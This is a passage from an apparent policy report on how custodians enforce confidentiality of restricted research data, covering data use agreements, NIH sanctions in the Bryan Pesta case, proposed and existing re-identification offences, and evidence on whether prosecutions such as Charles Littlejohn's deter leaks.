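A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, and can fine or jail a person who disobeys. To get an injunction, the custodian usually has to show that money would not repair the harm. ICPSR's agreement helps with this because the university acknowledges that a breach of confidentiality may cause irreparable harm. The NIMH Data Archive's *Data Use Certification* (2026), the contract for a mental health repository within NIH, states that NIH may apply for an injunction. The general NIH certification has no such clause, but a court can grant an injunction without one.

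Injunctions work best before the material has spread. If an archive learns that a departing researcher has kept a file, it can ask a judge to order him to delete it. Once he has posted the file on a public website, an order against him achieves little, because it would not bind others who had downloaded the file unless they were acting together with him and knew of the order.

The agreement itself also doesn't bind strangers, because a contract binds only those who agree to it. Someone who knowingly persuades a researcher to break the agreement may still be liable for interfering with it. That liability could apply to a buyer who bribes a researcher for a copy, but not to a blogger who later finds the same file on a forum.

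A data use agreement is also harder for a private party to enforce against a state university. The Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution generally protects states, and usually their universities, from private damages suits in federal court. Many states allow contract claims in their own courts, though often with caps or special procedures. The Amendment does not bar suits by the federal government, so NIH could sue a state university in some cases where a private non-profit, such as an AI evaluator, could not.

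State law may also prevent a public university from indemnifying a custodian (promising to cover its losses). Under ICPSR's agreement, the researcher's university indemnifies the University of Michigan only as far as the law permits, and keeps any immunity it has. NIH does not ask for indemnity, and each party bears the losses from its own activities. A custodian could sue the researcher personally, but few professors could cover the losses from a serious leak.

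### Sanctions that need no court

A custodian can impose some sanctions without proving that anyone suffered a loss. NIH can suspend a researcher's access to all its restricted genetic data, including datasets the researcher has handled properly, and it can end the agreement at any time for any reason. ICPSR can ban a user permanently or cut off the user's whole institution. Because a university could lose access for all its researchers, it has good reason to monitor each of them.

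ICPSR's agreement also requires the university that employs the researcher to investigate any violation ICPSR alleges, under the university's own rules on scientific misconduct. If the university confirms the allegation, it must treat the violation as a breach of those rules. ICPSR reminds users that university discipline can include loss of tenure and dismissal. ICPSR may also inform research funders. If someone has violated the confidentiality of human subjects, ICPSR may report the case to a federal office whose investigation could lead to the suspension of all the university's research grants.

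NIH uses its powers sparingly. It gave GAO information on 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were failures to cite an NIH database in a publication, which GAO did not consider a security issue. The more serious ones included seven projects that went beyond the approved request, seven security breaches and three cases in which unapproved people had access. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases, and nine were still under investigation in September 2024. It often imposed none on researchers who reported a violation themselves and quickly corrected it, which is sensible because the agency relies on people to come forward.

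A New York Times investigation, *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), found more cases over a longer period, with at least 63 incidents in government records since 2007. NIH approved more than 92,000 requests over the same period, or about 1,460 for every known incident, not counting any violations that went unreported. McIntire also reports that NIH suspended access and demanded the destruction of data in dozens of cases. NIH seems tougher by this account than by GAO's figures, though the two counts cover different years.

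### How Bryan Pesta used the Philadelphia data

The Pesta case led to the heaviest of these penalties. Pesta joined Cleveland State University, a public university in Ohio, in 1998 and gained tenure in 2010. Judge Helene White described what happened in *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (2025), her November 4 opinion for the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit.

Around March 2018, Pesta met John Fuerst, and they discussed a project on race and IQ scores and how to get the data for it. They wanted the genetic data, cognitive ability measures and other records from a study of around 10,000 adolescents in the Philadelphia area. NIH restricted access to these records, partly because misleading or degrading uses could make people less willing to join future studies.

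Pesta sent NIH three requests that year, which he said he and Fuerst had drafted together:

- In April he proposed to study whether the sexes differ in general cognitive ability.
- In July he proposed to study whether genetic ancestry predicts mental health.
- In September he proposed to compare ways of building polygenic scores, which combine many genetic differences to predict a trait, and to test how well they work across ethnic groups. The traits he named were schizophrenia and "educational attainment / intelligence".

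None of these clearly described a study of whether genes explain racial differences in intelligence. Emails from the later lawsuit suggest this was deliberate. According to McIntire, Fuerst wrote to Pesta in March 2018 that a focus on gender differences would be "a sneaky way" to get data for the other subject. Pesta told McIntire that he had not misled NIH. He was more open with his own university, Cleveland State. In September 2018 he asked for a paid sabbatical to study whether ancestry estimates predict cognitive ability, and the university approved it without objecting to the subject.

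Pesta then uploaded some of the genetic data to a server in the Netherlands that runs a program for predicting skin, hair and eye colour from DNA. He did not have NIH's permission, which he later called an oversight, and he said NIH had approved the same program for other researchers. He also analysed the data on a personal computer, although he had told the university that he would use its laptop.

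*Global Ancestry and Cognitive Ability*, by Pesta, Fuerst, Jordan Lasker and Emil Kirkegaard, was published on August 30, 2019. It presented genetics as a possible partial explanation for differences in average intelligence between groups. The journal had accepted the paper on August 28, but Pesta did not mention it when he renewed his second request on August 29. He argued that a renewal required him to report only official publications, and the paper was not yet out.

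### NIH's sanctions and the dismissal

Researchers at other universities complained to Cleveland State in September 2019. The same month, NIH ordered Pesta to stop all work with the Philadelphia data and asked who had access to it. In reply, Pesta cited his second and third requests and denied any violation. He said that Lasker and Kirkegaard had no access to the restricted data, and that NIH had told Fuerst he did not need his own application because he was Pesta's research assistant.

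The investigation took another 20 months, and in December 2019 both NIH and the university approved a renewal of the third request. In May 2021 NIH found three violations. Pesta had done research outside the second request for another paper on polygenic scores and intelligence. He had also shared data with an unapproved service, the Dutch server, and failed to report *Global Ancestry*.

NIH revoked Pesta's access for three years and barred him from using restricted data through anyone else's request. Cleveland State's provost called this the most serious sanction NIH had ever imposed on a principal investigator. NIH also told the university to ensure the data were destroyed and to explain how it trained its staff. When Pesta appealed, NIH upheld its findings in August 2021 and cited further violations, because Fuerst apparently still had data and refused to destroy them.

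Cleveland State had already reprimanded Pesta in June 2021. A committee of three academics then investigated him and reported four kinds of misconduct:

- He had used NIH data without authority.
- He was a named co-author of a paper published after NIH had refused permission.
- He had not obtained approval from the university's ethics board for uses outside the agreement.
- He had spent money from a foundation he ran with Fuerst on university research without the university's approval.

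The provost decided that he should be dismissed. A second committee, which included members of his union, agreed unanimously, and the university dismissed him in late February 2022. The union declined to take his case to arbitration because it expected to lose.

Both institutions that punished Pesta had a continuing relationship with him. NIH had data he wanted, and Cleveland State paid his salary. The university also needed to keep NIH's trust, which White notes Pesta did not dispute. Neither institution had to prove in court how much harm the misuse had caused.

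### Why the First Amendment claim failed

Pesta sued several university officials, claiming that they had investigated and dismissed him for the content of his paper. He could bring this claim under the First Amendment because Cleveland State is a public university, and the amendment does not limit how private universities punish speech.

To succeed, Pesta had to show that the Constitution protected his conduct, that the officials' response was severe enough to deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that his protected conduct at least partly motivated their response. Even then, the officials could win by proving that they would have responded the same way without that motive.

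Pesta had some evidence of bias. One member of the first committee had urged her colleagues to condemn his research more strongly as unethical. The committee apparently never passed his written questions to the people who had complained about him, which White calls concerning. She also accepts that the university's conflict-of-interest policy may have been unclear about payments from non-profits.

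The court nonetheless held that no reasonable jury could find that the paper's content had motivated the dismissal. The first committee had left much of the disputed language out of its report because it considered the research's content irrelevant to its task. The university had known about the subject since the sabbatical request and had raised no concerns. Pesta also offered no example of a colleague whom the university had treated more leniently for similar conduct.

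The court added that the officials would have dismissed him anyway. He admitted the upload and, on appeal, did not address his failure to report *Global Ancestry*. He argued that his third request covered the paper. White replied that the request was to compare methods of building scores, but the paper drew causal conclusions about racial differences.

The appeals court ruled only on the officials' motive. It did not decide whether Cleveland State could have dismissed Pesta for the paper itself. The trial judge had suggested that the university probably could have, because public employees do not speak as citizens when they speak as part of their official duties. The appeals court's opinion is also unpublished, so it does not bind later panels of the court. A public university that dismissed a researcher over a single late report, after he had published something unpopular, might well have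 a harder time in court.

### The ABCD data

NIH's sanctions came too late to protect a second, larger dataset. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed more than 11,000 American children with brain scans, DNA samples and clinical tests. NIH approved Pesta's request for the ABCD data about a year after it ordered him to stop work on the Philadelphia data, while it was still investigating him. McIntire asked NIH why it had approved the request and got no answer.

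McIntire reports that a group of researchers including Fuerst, Lasker and Kirkegaard has since used the ABCD data in at least 16 papers that claim to find biological evidence of racial differences in intelligence. Mainstream geneticists reject this work as biased and unscientific. The group's members were not eligible for the data themselves. In 2024 some of them published a book that mentions the ABCD Study about 200 times.

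The ABCD Study's scientists have disputed parts of this account in *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*. They state that Pesta himself published no articles using ABCD data and object that the Times credited him with 16, but the copy of McIntire's article that the Vermont legislature has posted attributes the papers to the group. The scientists do agree that Pesta gave NIH misleading information and shared the data with an unauthorised person, who then posted material on social media and in outlets outside the scientific mainstream. They also stress that the data contained no names or birth dates and that nobody's identity became known, but sharing the data still broke the agreement.

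The contract's sanctions therefore applied to Pesta, the employed professor, but not to his collaborators or the copies of the data. Fuerst had no job at Cleveland State to lose, and he declined to speak to its committee. If Pesta was right that Fuerst needed no application, Fuerst had access through Pesta's signature, which would weaken any contract claim against Fuerst. A personal pledge from Fuerst, like the one ICPSR requires, would have strengthened such a claim. Pesta told the university that he had destroyed his own data, but he could not say for certain whether Fuerst had made a copy from the computer in Pesta's home. NIH could demand that Fuerst delete his files, but suspending Pesta did nothing to make Fuerst comply.

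A second breach of the ABCD data shows how little the agreement can do about deception. In 2024 a researcher in China obtained the data by faking an affiliation with an American university, according to a former NIH official and Terry Jernigan, one of the study's directors. NIH bars people in countries it regards as adversaries from having these data. The agreement depends on an employer standing behind each applicant, so a false affiliation removes both its main check and its main sanction. GAO's list of violations runs to May 2024 and, according to NIH, contains no incident involving one of these adversary countries. NIH must either have discovered this one later or left it out.

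### What NIH changed

NIH now provides the ABCD data through a new online portal, where users must first complete training on responsible use and pass a knowledge test. According to the ABCD Study, applicants must also belong to an approved institution and have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. NIH told McIntire that it had made changes to prevent another fraud like the one from China, but did not describe them. The March 2026 contract for the NIMH Data Archive does require an official to attest that the applicant is a permanent employee of the institution in a sufficiently senior post.

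Training should reduce careless mistakes, such as uploading data to an outside service without asking, but it would not stop an applicant who knows the rules and misdescribes his project. The bar on people with a record of misuse might not have stopped Pesta, because NIH had not yet ruled against him when it approved his ABCD request. To block a request like his, NIH would have to freeze new requests from applicants under investigation.

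In September 2025, NIH issued required security standards for data repositories (NIH, 2025). In December, it proposed a new policy on restricted data, citing a GAO recommendation that NIH monitor researchers' compliance proactively (NIH, 2025).

The NIH's All of Us programme, which is collecting genetic samples and health records from more than a million people, already relies less on researchers' promises. It makes researchers analyse the data on its cloud platform instead of downloading them. It also carries out random audits, and the platform alerts staff when someone moves a large amount of data. A researcher could still lie about his purpose, but he would find it much harder to leave a copy on a computer at home.

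## Agreements that carry a criminal penalty set by statute

NIH could suspend Pesta's access, but its agreement set no criminal penalty and gave NIH little power over his collaborators. A contract cannot create a criminal penalty by itself, because only a legislature can make something a crime. In a statute-backed agreement, people choose whether to sign, but a statute makes it a crime to break the agreement and sets the penalty. CIPSEA's agreements with designated agents already work this way, but only statistical agencies can use them.

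### Gellman's voluntary statute

In *The Deidentification Dilemma*, privacy consultant Robert Gellman (2010) proposed making agreements with statutory criminal penalties available to anyone who shares records about people after removing their names. He doubted that any technical method could always stop recipients from tracing such records back to individuals. He therefore wanted recipients to promise not to try and to be held accountable if they broke that promise, and he drafted a model bill, the Personal Data Deidentification Act.

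The bill would apply to a contract only if the parties specified in it that it was subject to the Act, or if another law required them to use the Act. Gellman compared this to arbitration agreements, which the law enforces but companies can decline to sign. After signing, however, the parties could not withdraw the shared data from the Act, whereas parties to an ordinary contract can usually agree to release each other at any time.

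The recipient of the data would have to:

- refrain from re-identifying anyone or trying to, and take reasonable steps to stop its staff and contractors from doing so;
- use the data only as the agreement allows, and pass them on only under another agreement that is subject to the Act;
- maintain reasonable safeguards;
- report any breach to a national privacy agency and to the organisation that supplied the data, and post a notice on its website for two years;
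- tell any future supplier about its breaches in the past ten years.

The supplier, which Gellman calls the discloser, would also have to report and publicise breaches. If it learned that someone might have re-identified the data, it would have to stop sending more. In return, it would get protection from lawsuits. For example, if a hospital shared records for research with a non-profit that had reported no breach in five years, patients could not sue the hospital over the disclosure unless it had been grossly negligent.

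Gellman's bill would create three felonies: wilfully disclosing data in violation of the Act, wilfully re-identifying someone or attempting to, and re-identifying someone or attempting to for gain or out of malice. Gellman left the prison terms blank. The felonies would apply to the data recipient and to its employees, contractors and other "related" parties, whether or not they had signed anything. He suggested a civil penalty of up to $2,000 for failing to report a breach.

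The people in the records would also get a clear right to sue. A patient who was re-identified because either party was careless could recover at least $1,000 for emotional harm or public embarrassment, without having to show a financial loss.

Such a statute would have had a limited effect in the Pesta case. Fuerst would probably have counted as a related party, so a prosecutor could have charged him if there was proof that he wilfully gave the data to someone the agreement did not allow to have it. But some of NIH's findings against Pesta concerned unapproved research and an unreported paper, and Gellman's bill makes neither a felony. The upload to the Dutch server might have been a disclosure, but Pesta called it an oversight, and the prosecutor would have had to prove that it was wilful.

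The bill also depends on each new recipient accepting the Act before getting the data. Someone who steals the file or finds it on a forum has not accepted it.

### Yakowitz's offence without an agreement

In *Tragedy of the Data Commons* (2011), the law professor Jane Yakowitz proposed an offence that would also apply to those people. Anyone who re-identified a person in a properly anonymised dataset would commit a federal crime if they disclosed that person's identity, together with a non-public fact, to anyone except the organisation that produced the data. Yakowitz argued that a general offence would protect everyone in the data equally and spare researchers and custodians the cost of negotiating contracts.

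Suppose a student downloads an anonymised hospital file from a public website, works out which record belongs to his neighbour, and tells his brother the diagnosis. Under Gellman's bill he commits no crime, because he has no connection to any agreement. Under Yakowitz's proposal he commits a crime when he tells his brother, but neither proposal covers him if he keeps the diagnosis to himself.

Yakowitz made the penalty depend on disclosure because she wanted to protect researchers who test whether anonymisation works. Under Gellman's bill, a wilful attempt at re-identification is itself a felony, so a recipient who tested the data could be prosecuted even if they reported their findings only to the custodian.

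The offence she proposed was part of a bargain that would make data easier to publish. Producers would be immune from most privacy claims if they removed direct identifiers and took one further precaution. They could either check that no combination of common traits, such as age, sex and location, picked out fewer than about five people, or release a sample whose membership outsiders could not work out. Recipients could then pass the data on freely. The offence would not apply if the producer had anonymised the data badly, so users would not be punished for the producer's mistake.

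*Criminal Prohibition of Wrongful Re‑identification* (Phillips, Dove and Knoppers, 2017) opposes such offences and points out a gap in Yakowitz's. A malicious person could publish a method for re-identifying everyone in a dataset without naming anybody, which could do as much harm as publishing the names. Yakowitz's offence does not seem to cover this, and widening it to cover methods would threaten the security researchers she wanted to protect.

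### The education statistics offence

American law already has an offence that applies without an agreement, but only for education data. Section 183 of the Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002 protects information collected by the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the Department of Education. The offence in subsection (d)(2) resembles section 214 of Title 13 and covers department staff and sworn persons, while the offence in subsection (d)(6) is much broader.

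In the U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education*, subsection (d)(6) applies to "Any person who uses any data provided by the Director" (the head of the Institute) "to identify any individual student, teacher, administrator, or other individual". The person must also knowingly disclose, publish or use the data for a non-statistical purpose. The offence also covers anyone who otherwise uses identifiable information for purposes other than research, statistics or evaluation, or who publishes data that reveal who supplied them. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, the latter set by the general law on fines. Congress enacted nearly the same words in 1994.

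The offence requires no oath, contract or government job. If a blogger found a restricted file on a forum, worked out which pupil had failed a test and published the name, the wording of the offence would cover him just as it covers the researcher who leaked the file. He might have a First Amendment defence if the information was true and of public concern, but that defence would be weak for a single pupil's test result.

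Section 183 also forbids letting unauthorised people examine individual reports. Breaking this rule is an offence for sworn staff, but subsection (d)(6) does not cover it. Someone who is not sworn staff may therefore commit no crime by privately giving the file to another researcher, as long as they identify nobody.

The offence also covers files that anyone can download. The National Center for Education Statistics' *NCES Data Use Agreement* warns users of public data, who have not signed a licence, that any effort to determine someone's identity is illegal and can lead to felony charges. The warning may go further than the statute, which does not clearly cover a failed attempt.

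### How the education licence works

The National Center for Education Statistics, part of the Institute, requires a licence for its more detailed files. The Center's *IES Data Security Application ICR Application Documents* (2023) contain the licence and its accompanying affidavit. A university official with authority to bind the institution and the senior researcher in charge of the project both sign the licence. No more than seven people may see the data unless the Institute agrees in writing.

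Each of those people, including typists and computer technicians, must swear or affirm an affidavit before a notary. They promise to use identifiable information only for the approved statistical or research purposes, not to reveal any respondent's identity, and not to let any unauthorised person examine individual reports. The maximum prison term and fine appear directly below the signature.

The licence also has terms like those in an ordinary data use agreement. The team must keep the data on a computer with no network connection and send its drafts to the Institute before showing them to anyone who has not signed an affidavit. Inspectors may visit unannounced. If the Institute wants to revoke the licence, the university has 30 days to reply in writing, and the Director normally decides within another 45 days.

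The licence's penalty clause cites CIPSEA, the Privacy Act and subsection (d)(2), the offence for department staff and sworn persons, but not the offence that covers any person. Subsection (d)(2) may not cover university researchers, because its wording could mean either that anyone who has sworn is liable or that only department staff who have sworn are. The Act lets the Director swear in outsiders as temporary staff, but only to assist with the Director's own work, so a sociologist writing her own book may not qualify.

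Subsection (d)(6) largely removes this problem because it covers her whether or not she counts as staff. The affidavit is still useful as evidence that she knew the rules. If she accidentally left a printout on a train, she would probably not commit a crime under (d)(2), which requires a knowing disclosure, but the Institute could still revoke the licence.

According to an archived inspection manual from the Institute of Education Sciences, prosecution follows only after reasonable efforts to achieve compliance. This is milder than the licensing documents suggest, since the security plan requires a warning on the computer that unauthorised access "will Result in Prosecution".

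Recent staff cuts have probably made enforcement weaker still. The American Educational Research Association's *Protecting Education Research at the Department of Education* reports that the Trump administration cut the Center from 105 employees to three and was blocking all new licences for restricted data. The Institute did abandon a plan to end remote access to restricted data after the Institute for Higher Education Policy (IHEP) sued, according to IHEP's *Big Win* (2025). The criminal penalty remains law, but three employees cannot inspect many universities.

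### What the 2005 panel recommended

The 2005 National Research Council panel on access to research data quoted subsection (d)(6) in full and wanted other agencies to have similar penalties. It noted that the duty to protect respondents fell mainly on the organisations that collected the data, which gave them a reason not to share it. A penalty for users would shift some of that burden to them.

For public data, the panel recommended that every release carry a warning against identifying respondents, and that users confirm they had read it. It also said that agencies should give access only to people who agreed to the confidentiality rules, and that wilful misuse should carry "meaningful penalties". For restricted data, it recommended that agencies use licences more, and back them with audits and legal penalties. Many of these changes would have needed new legislation.

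The panel's plan for public data falls between the two later proposals. Like Gellman, the panel wanted users to agree to the rules first, but for every public file from a federal statistical agency, not only where the parties chose it. The panel accepted that the penalties might be hard to enforce, especially for public data, but thought they would still express the profession's norms.

Reviews of the education licences had mostly found carelessness, so a penalty for wilful misuse would not have applied to most known violations. Audits could at least detect careless violations. When Congress re-enacted CIPSEA in 2019, it did not extend the criminal penalty to the general public.

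### Australia's bill of 2016

Australia considered creating a criminal offence that would apply to the general public after one of its own data releases went wrong. In 2016 the government published medical billing records from 1984 to 2014 for a random 10% of Medicare patients. It had encrypted the ID numbers of the patients and their healthcare providers. That September, academics at the University of Melbourne privately told the government that they had decrypted the providers' numbers. The government withdrew the file, but people had already downloaded it 1,500 times, and Phillips and colleagues report that there was no way to identify them.

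On 28 September the Attorney-General announced a new offence, and the government introduced a bill two weeks later. The bill would have made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to intentionally re-identify data that a government agency had published as de-identified. Disclosing the result would also have been a crime, even if the re-identification was accidental. Anyone who discovered that they had re-identified data and failed to notify the agency would have faced a civil penalty.

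Security researchers would have had little protection. A minister could have exempted some research, but defendants would have had to prove that an exception applied to them. The offences would also have applied retroactively from the day of the announcement, just before the Melbourne team published its findings. The team argued that if the rules had been in force earlier, it might never have found the flaw and the file would still be online.

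In February 2017 a majority of a Senate committee supported the bill, while Labor and Green members opposed it. That December, with the bill still pending, the Melbourne team reported that some patients in the file could also be identified from a few known facts, such as the dates of medical procedures. The Senate never passed the bill, and it lapsed when that Parliament ended in 2019.

### Section 171 of the UK Data Protection Act

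Britain enacted a similar offence with better protection for researchers. In 2016 an official review of health data called for criminal penalties for deliberate and negligent re-identification. Section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to re-identify de-identified personal data knowingly or recklessly, but not negligently, without the consent of the organisation that de-identified them. The only penalty is a fine, which is unlimited in England and Wales.

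A person can commit an offence under section 171 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 without having signed a data use agreement. For example, someone in London who bought a stolen copy of UK Biobank's records and worked out whose they were could be guilty. A second offence covers people who knowingly or recklessly process data that someone else has unlawfully re-identified, so it can apply to someone who obtains the data later. But section 171 does not punish someone who reposts the records without identifying anyone, and British prosecutors would struggle to act against a buyer in China.

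The Act has a specific defence for people who test de-identification, set out in section 172. The tester must:

- have acted to test how well the de-identification worked;
- have had no intention of causing or threatening damage or distress;
- have reasonably believed that the re-identification was justified in the public interest;
- have notified the Information Commissioner or the organisation responsible without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible.

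The Melbourne researchers could probably have met these conditions, since they told the government before they published. Other defences cover preventing crime, acting in the public interest, and some journalism and academic work. Because the accused has to prove the defence, a cautious researcher would still want the custodian's consent before starting.

### Lying to a federal custodian

A false statement in a data use agreement with a federal agency may be a crime even if the agreement lists no penalty. Section 1001 of Title 18 makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A statement is material if it could influence the agency's decision. The law also covers false documents and the concealment of a material fact by a trick or scheme. The maximum sentence in most cases is five years in prison.

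The law would apply most clearly to people who get access by deception. The researcher in China who reportedly faked an affiliation with an American university to get the ABCD data made a false statement that mattered, because NIH would have refused the request without it. American prosecutors probably couldn't arrest him unless he traveled, but they could more easily use the law against someone who did the same from within the United States.

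An incomplete research description is harder to prosecute. Pesta denies having misled NIH about his plans. In a case like his, a prosecutor would have to prove either that the applicant made a statement he knew was false when he made it, or that he had a duty to disclose what he left out. If he intended to do the study he described, the statement was true, even if he also had another in mind.

Section 1001 also applies to what recipients tell an agency later. If a researcher certifies to NIH that she has destroyed her files, knowing that a copy remains at home, she risks prosecution even if she never swore an oath. But someone who sincerely promises to keep data confidential and discloses them a year later has broken the contract without making a false statement.

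Section 1001 is less useful to private custodians. It does not usually cover a lie to ICPSR or to a non-profit AI evaluator unless the federal government has a sufficient role, for example because the custodian runs a programme for an agency. Courts have applied it to some false statements made to private bodies that spend federal money, but a custodian could not rely on this merely because it once received a grant.

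### The 2025 rule on bulk sensitive data

In April 2025 the Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data (28 CFR Part 202) created a new criminal risk for private holders of genetic data. Until then, contracts were the main control on many sales of such data to foreign buyers. The rule restricts access by six countries (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and by companies and people with specified ties to them.

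Suppose a private American biobank wants to license 5,000 genomes to a drug company in Shanghai. Previously the two could have agreed on confidentiality and security terms and gone ahead. The deal is now generally illegal because the rule covers human genomic data on more than 100 Americans, even if the data is anonymised or encrypted.

The penalties come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American economic sanctions. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum prison term under Title 13 or CIPSEA. The government can also seek civil penalties without proving that the violation was wilful.

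The rule also requires some contracts to include specific terms. If the biobank licenses the same genomes to a company in France, the contract must forbid the company to resell or relicense them to any of the six countries or to people tied to those countries. The biobank must report known or suspected breaches of that term within 14 days. Under Gellman's bill the parties choose whether to accept the statute, but under this rule the American supplier breaks the law if it omits the clause.

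The rule is aimed at commercial dealings, including sales, licences, jobs and investments. The Justice Department has explained that research collaborations without payment or other consideration generally fall outside it. A professor who gives a friend a free copy or accidentally posts the file online is therefore unlikely to violate the rule, but may violate his data use agreement.

Transactions under a grant, contract or other agreement with the federal government are also exempt, which covers much NIH-funded research. A researcher could hardly claim this exemption for a sale that NIH's own agreement forbids, because the sale would not be made under that agreement. A researcher who secretly sold a restricted NIH dataset to a Chinese company could face prison as well as the loss of access.

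## Whether the threat of punishment deters leaks

Custodians who can invoke a criminal statute tend to assume that its penalty deters leaks. This assumption is hard to test because prosecutors have rarely used the statutes and nobody knows how many leaks go unnoticed.

### The prosecution record

A search of public sources found no prosecutions under section 214 of Title 13 or section 3572(f) of CIPSEA. It also found no official confirmation that there has never been one, so an old or little-reported case may exist. The Census Bureau nonetheless tells the public that anyone who breaks its secrecy law "will face severe penalties".

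Britain has had at least one prosecution for unlawful disclosure of census information. According to Hansard (1991), the official record of debates, a member of Parliament asked about such prosecutions in December 1991, and a health minister replied that an enumerator (a census field worker) had been prosecuted after the 1971 census and that there had been no prosecutions so far over the 1991 census. He did not give the outcome of the enumerator's case.

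Prosecutions are also rare under the privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers most American hospitals, doctors and health insurers. Phillips and colleagues report fewer than two dozen criminal proceedings in the rule's history, but their source is a 2015 news report, and a search found no newer total. Section 1905 of Title 18, a general offence for federal staff who disclose confidential information, had led to two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026 by August, according to TRAC, which compiles data on federal prosecutions.

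Employers seem to punish people far more often than courts do. The campaign group Big Brother Watch compiled three years of British data breaches, over which 50 people were dismissed, another 39 resigned, and one faced criminal sanctions (The Register, 2015). The group concluded that current penalties do not deter people who are seriously considering breaking the law, but its figures cannot establish that because they include only breaches that happened. Most of these breaches also came from human error, which a threat of prison would do little to prevent.

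### Disputes over federal data in 2025 and 2026

Recent disputes over access to federal data have led to some referrals, but a search found none under Title 13 or CIPSEA.

The best-documented dispute concerns Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) staff working inside the Social Security Administration. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that they had shared Social Security data through an outside server the agency had not approved (Luhby and Sneed, 2026, *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing*). One of them had also signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The agency had seen no evidence that the group received any data.

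The Social Security Administration made two referrals to the Office of Special Counsel in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *DOGE likely violated order on Social Security data, court filing shows*. Both were under the Hatch Act, which restricts federal employees' political activity. Employees who violate it mainly risk losing their jobs. The Week's *DOGE shared Social Security data, DOJ says* reports that two members of Congress wanted prosecutions and that outside lawyers thought the DOGE staff had probably also violated the Privacy Act. Title 13 and CIPSEA were unlikely to apply because the agency collects these records to run a benefits programme, not for statistics.

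The case also shows how slow detection can be. The DOGE employee signed the voter agreement in March 2025, and the agency discovered it in November while reviewing its records for other purposes. In January 2026 the agency still could not tell what data had gone to the outside server.

In a separate complaint, an anonymous whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer had told colleagues at his new company that he had two Social Security databases, and that he expected a presidential pardon if his plans for the data proved illegal, according to The Washington Post's *Whistleblower claims ex-DOGE member says he took Social Security data*. His lawyer denied any wrongdoing, and neither the Social Security Administration nor the company found evidence to confirm the claims. The agency's inspector general was investigating in March 2026. True or not, the allegation illustrates how a president's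 power to cancel federal criminal penalties weakens them. A pardon would not, however, require an employer to rehire the engineer or a custodian to trust him with data again.

The Census Bureau was not implicated in the lawsuits over DOGE's access, according to NPR's *How DOGE's push to amass data could hurt the reliability* (2025). A later dispute does involve the Bureau, which in August 2026 published an analysis comparing voter records with citizenship records to look for noncitizen voting in 2020. Oversight Democrats (2026), the minority members of a House committee, sent the Bureau a letter that called this a misuse of agency resources and demanded that it rescind the analysis. A search found no criminal referral. Section 214 punishes disclosure, so it would be hard to apply to misuse within the Bureau, even if the matching was improper.

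### The Littlejohn case

Leakers can face five years in prison under tax secrecy law, as under section 214, and prosecutors have used the tax law. The most prominent defendant is Charles Littlejohn, who took a job as a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 2017 to leak President Trump's tax returns.

The appeals court described Littlejohn's methods in *United States of America, Appellee v. Charles Edward Littlejohn, Appellant*, published on FindLaw. He searched an IRS database with broad terms so that his interest in Trump would not trigger an alert. He moved the results to a private website, which avoided the controls on downloads, and then copied them to his own devices, including an iPod. In 2019 he gave Trump's records to a New York Times reporter. He also leaked the tax information of about 7,600 wealthy people and 600 entities to the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, which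 used data on at least 152 of them in about 50 articles.

Littlejohn pleaded guilty in 2023 to one count of unauthorised disclosure. In January 2024 the trial judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum for that count, although the federal sentencing guidelines recommended 12 to 18 months. The appeals court upheld the sentence on July 17, 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Upholds 5-Year Sentence for Leaker*, 2026). He was also fined $5,000, which the court called the statutory maximum. The opinion does not mention the general law on fines, which seems to allow $250,000. That omission is some reason to doubt that a court would apply the higher figure under section 214, which has similar wording.

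The trial judge reasoned that only the maximum sentence would sufficiently deter other officials and contractors from doing what Littlejohn did. But Littlejohn had leaked despite regular training over several years on the criminal consequences of disclosing tax data. At his sentencing he said he had acted with "full knowledge that I would likely end up in a courtroom" (CBS News, *Feds yank contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton after Trump tax leak*). He did destroy the virtual machines he had used and delete files from his work laptop, so he may have hoped to avoid or at least delay being caught. Still, he believed that voters should see Trump's returns before an election, and a longer sentence would probably not have changed his mind.

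One such case does not show that the penalty is useless, because court records include only people whom the threat failed to stop. Other IRS contractors may have considered a leak and decided against it for fear of prison.

Littlejohn's sentence was also unusually long. His lawyers cited 27 other cases, nine of them under the same section of the tax code, and almost all had ended in shorter prison terms. The court replied that most of those cases involved fewer records and victims. He will probably not serve the full five years. Free Beacon's *Appeals Court Affirms 5-Year Prison Term for Source who Leaked Tax Info* gives his scheduled release date as August 8, 2027, about 42 months after his sentencing.

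In January 2026 the Treasury Department cancelled all 31 of its contracts with his former employer, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, because it judged that the firm had failed to protect taxpayer data. The contracts were worth a total of $4.8 million a year. Cancelling contracts cannot deter an employee who is already willing to go to prison, but it gives other contractors a reason to monitor what their staff download.

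### What a short list of prosecutions can mean

A secrecy law may lead to few or no prosecutions because the threat of prison works, because approved researchers have little wish to leak, because custodians fail to notice leaks, or because agencies notice them and deal with them quietly. Any of these could explain why there are no recorded prosecutions under Title 13.

If custodians detect 20 percent of leaks and 2 percent of detected leaks end in prison, any one leak has a 0.4 percent chance of leading to prison. With 100 leaks, the chance that nobody goes to prison is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67 percent. An absence of prison sentences would therefore be weak evidence that there had been no leaks rather than a hundred.

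Fear of punishment may well not be the reason researchers rarely leak data. In 2005 the National Research Council found no documented evidence that misuse of research data had harmed anyone, although it added that very little was known about how many breaches had occurred. In 2017 Phillips and colleagues wrote that very few malicious breaches of health research data had come to light. The known re-identification attacks seemed to come from security researchers looking for weaknesses. Criminals preferred hospital records that still included names, though this could change if hospitals improved their security.

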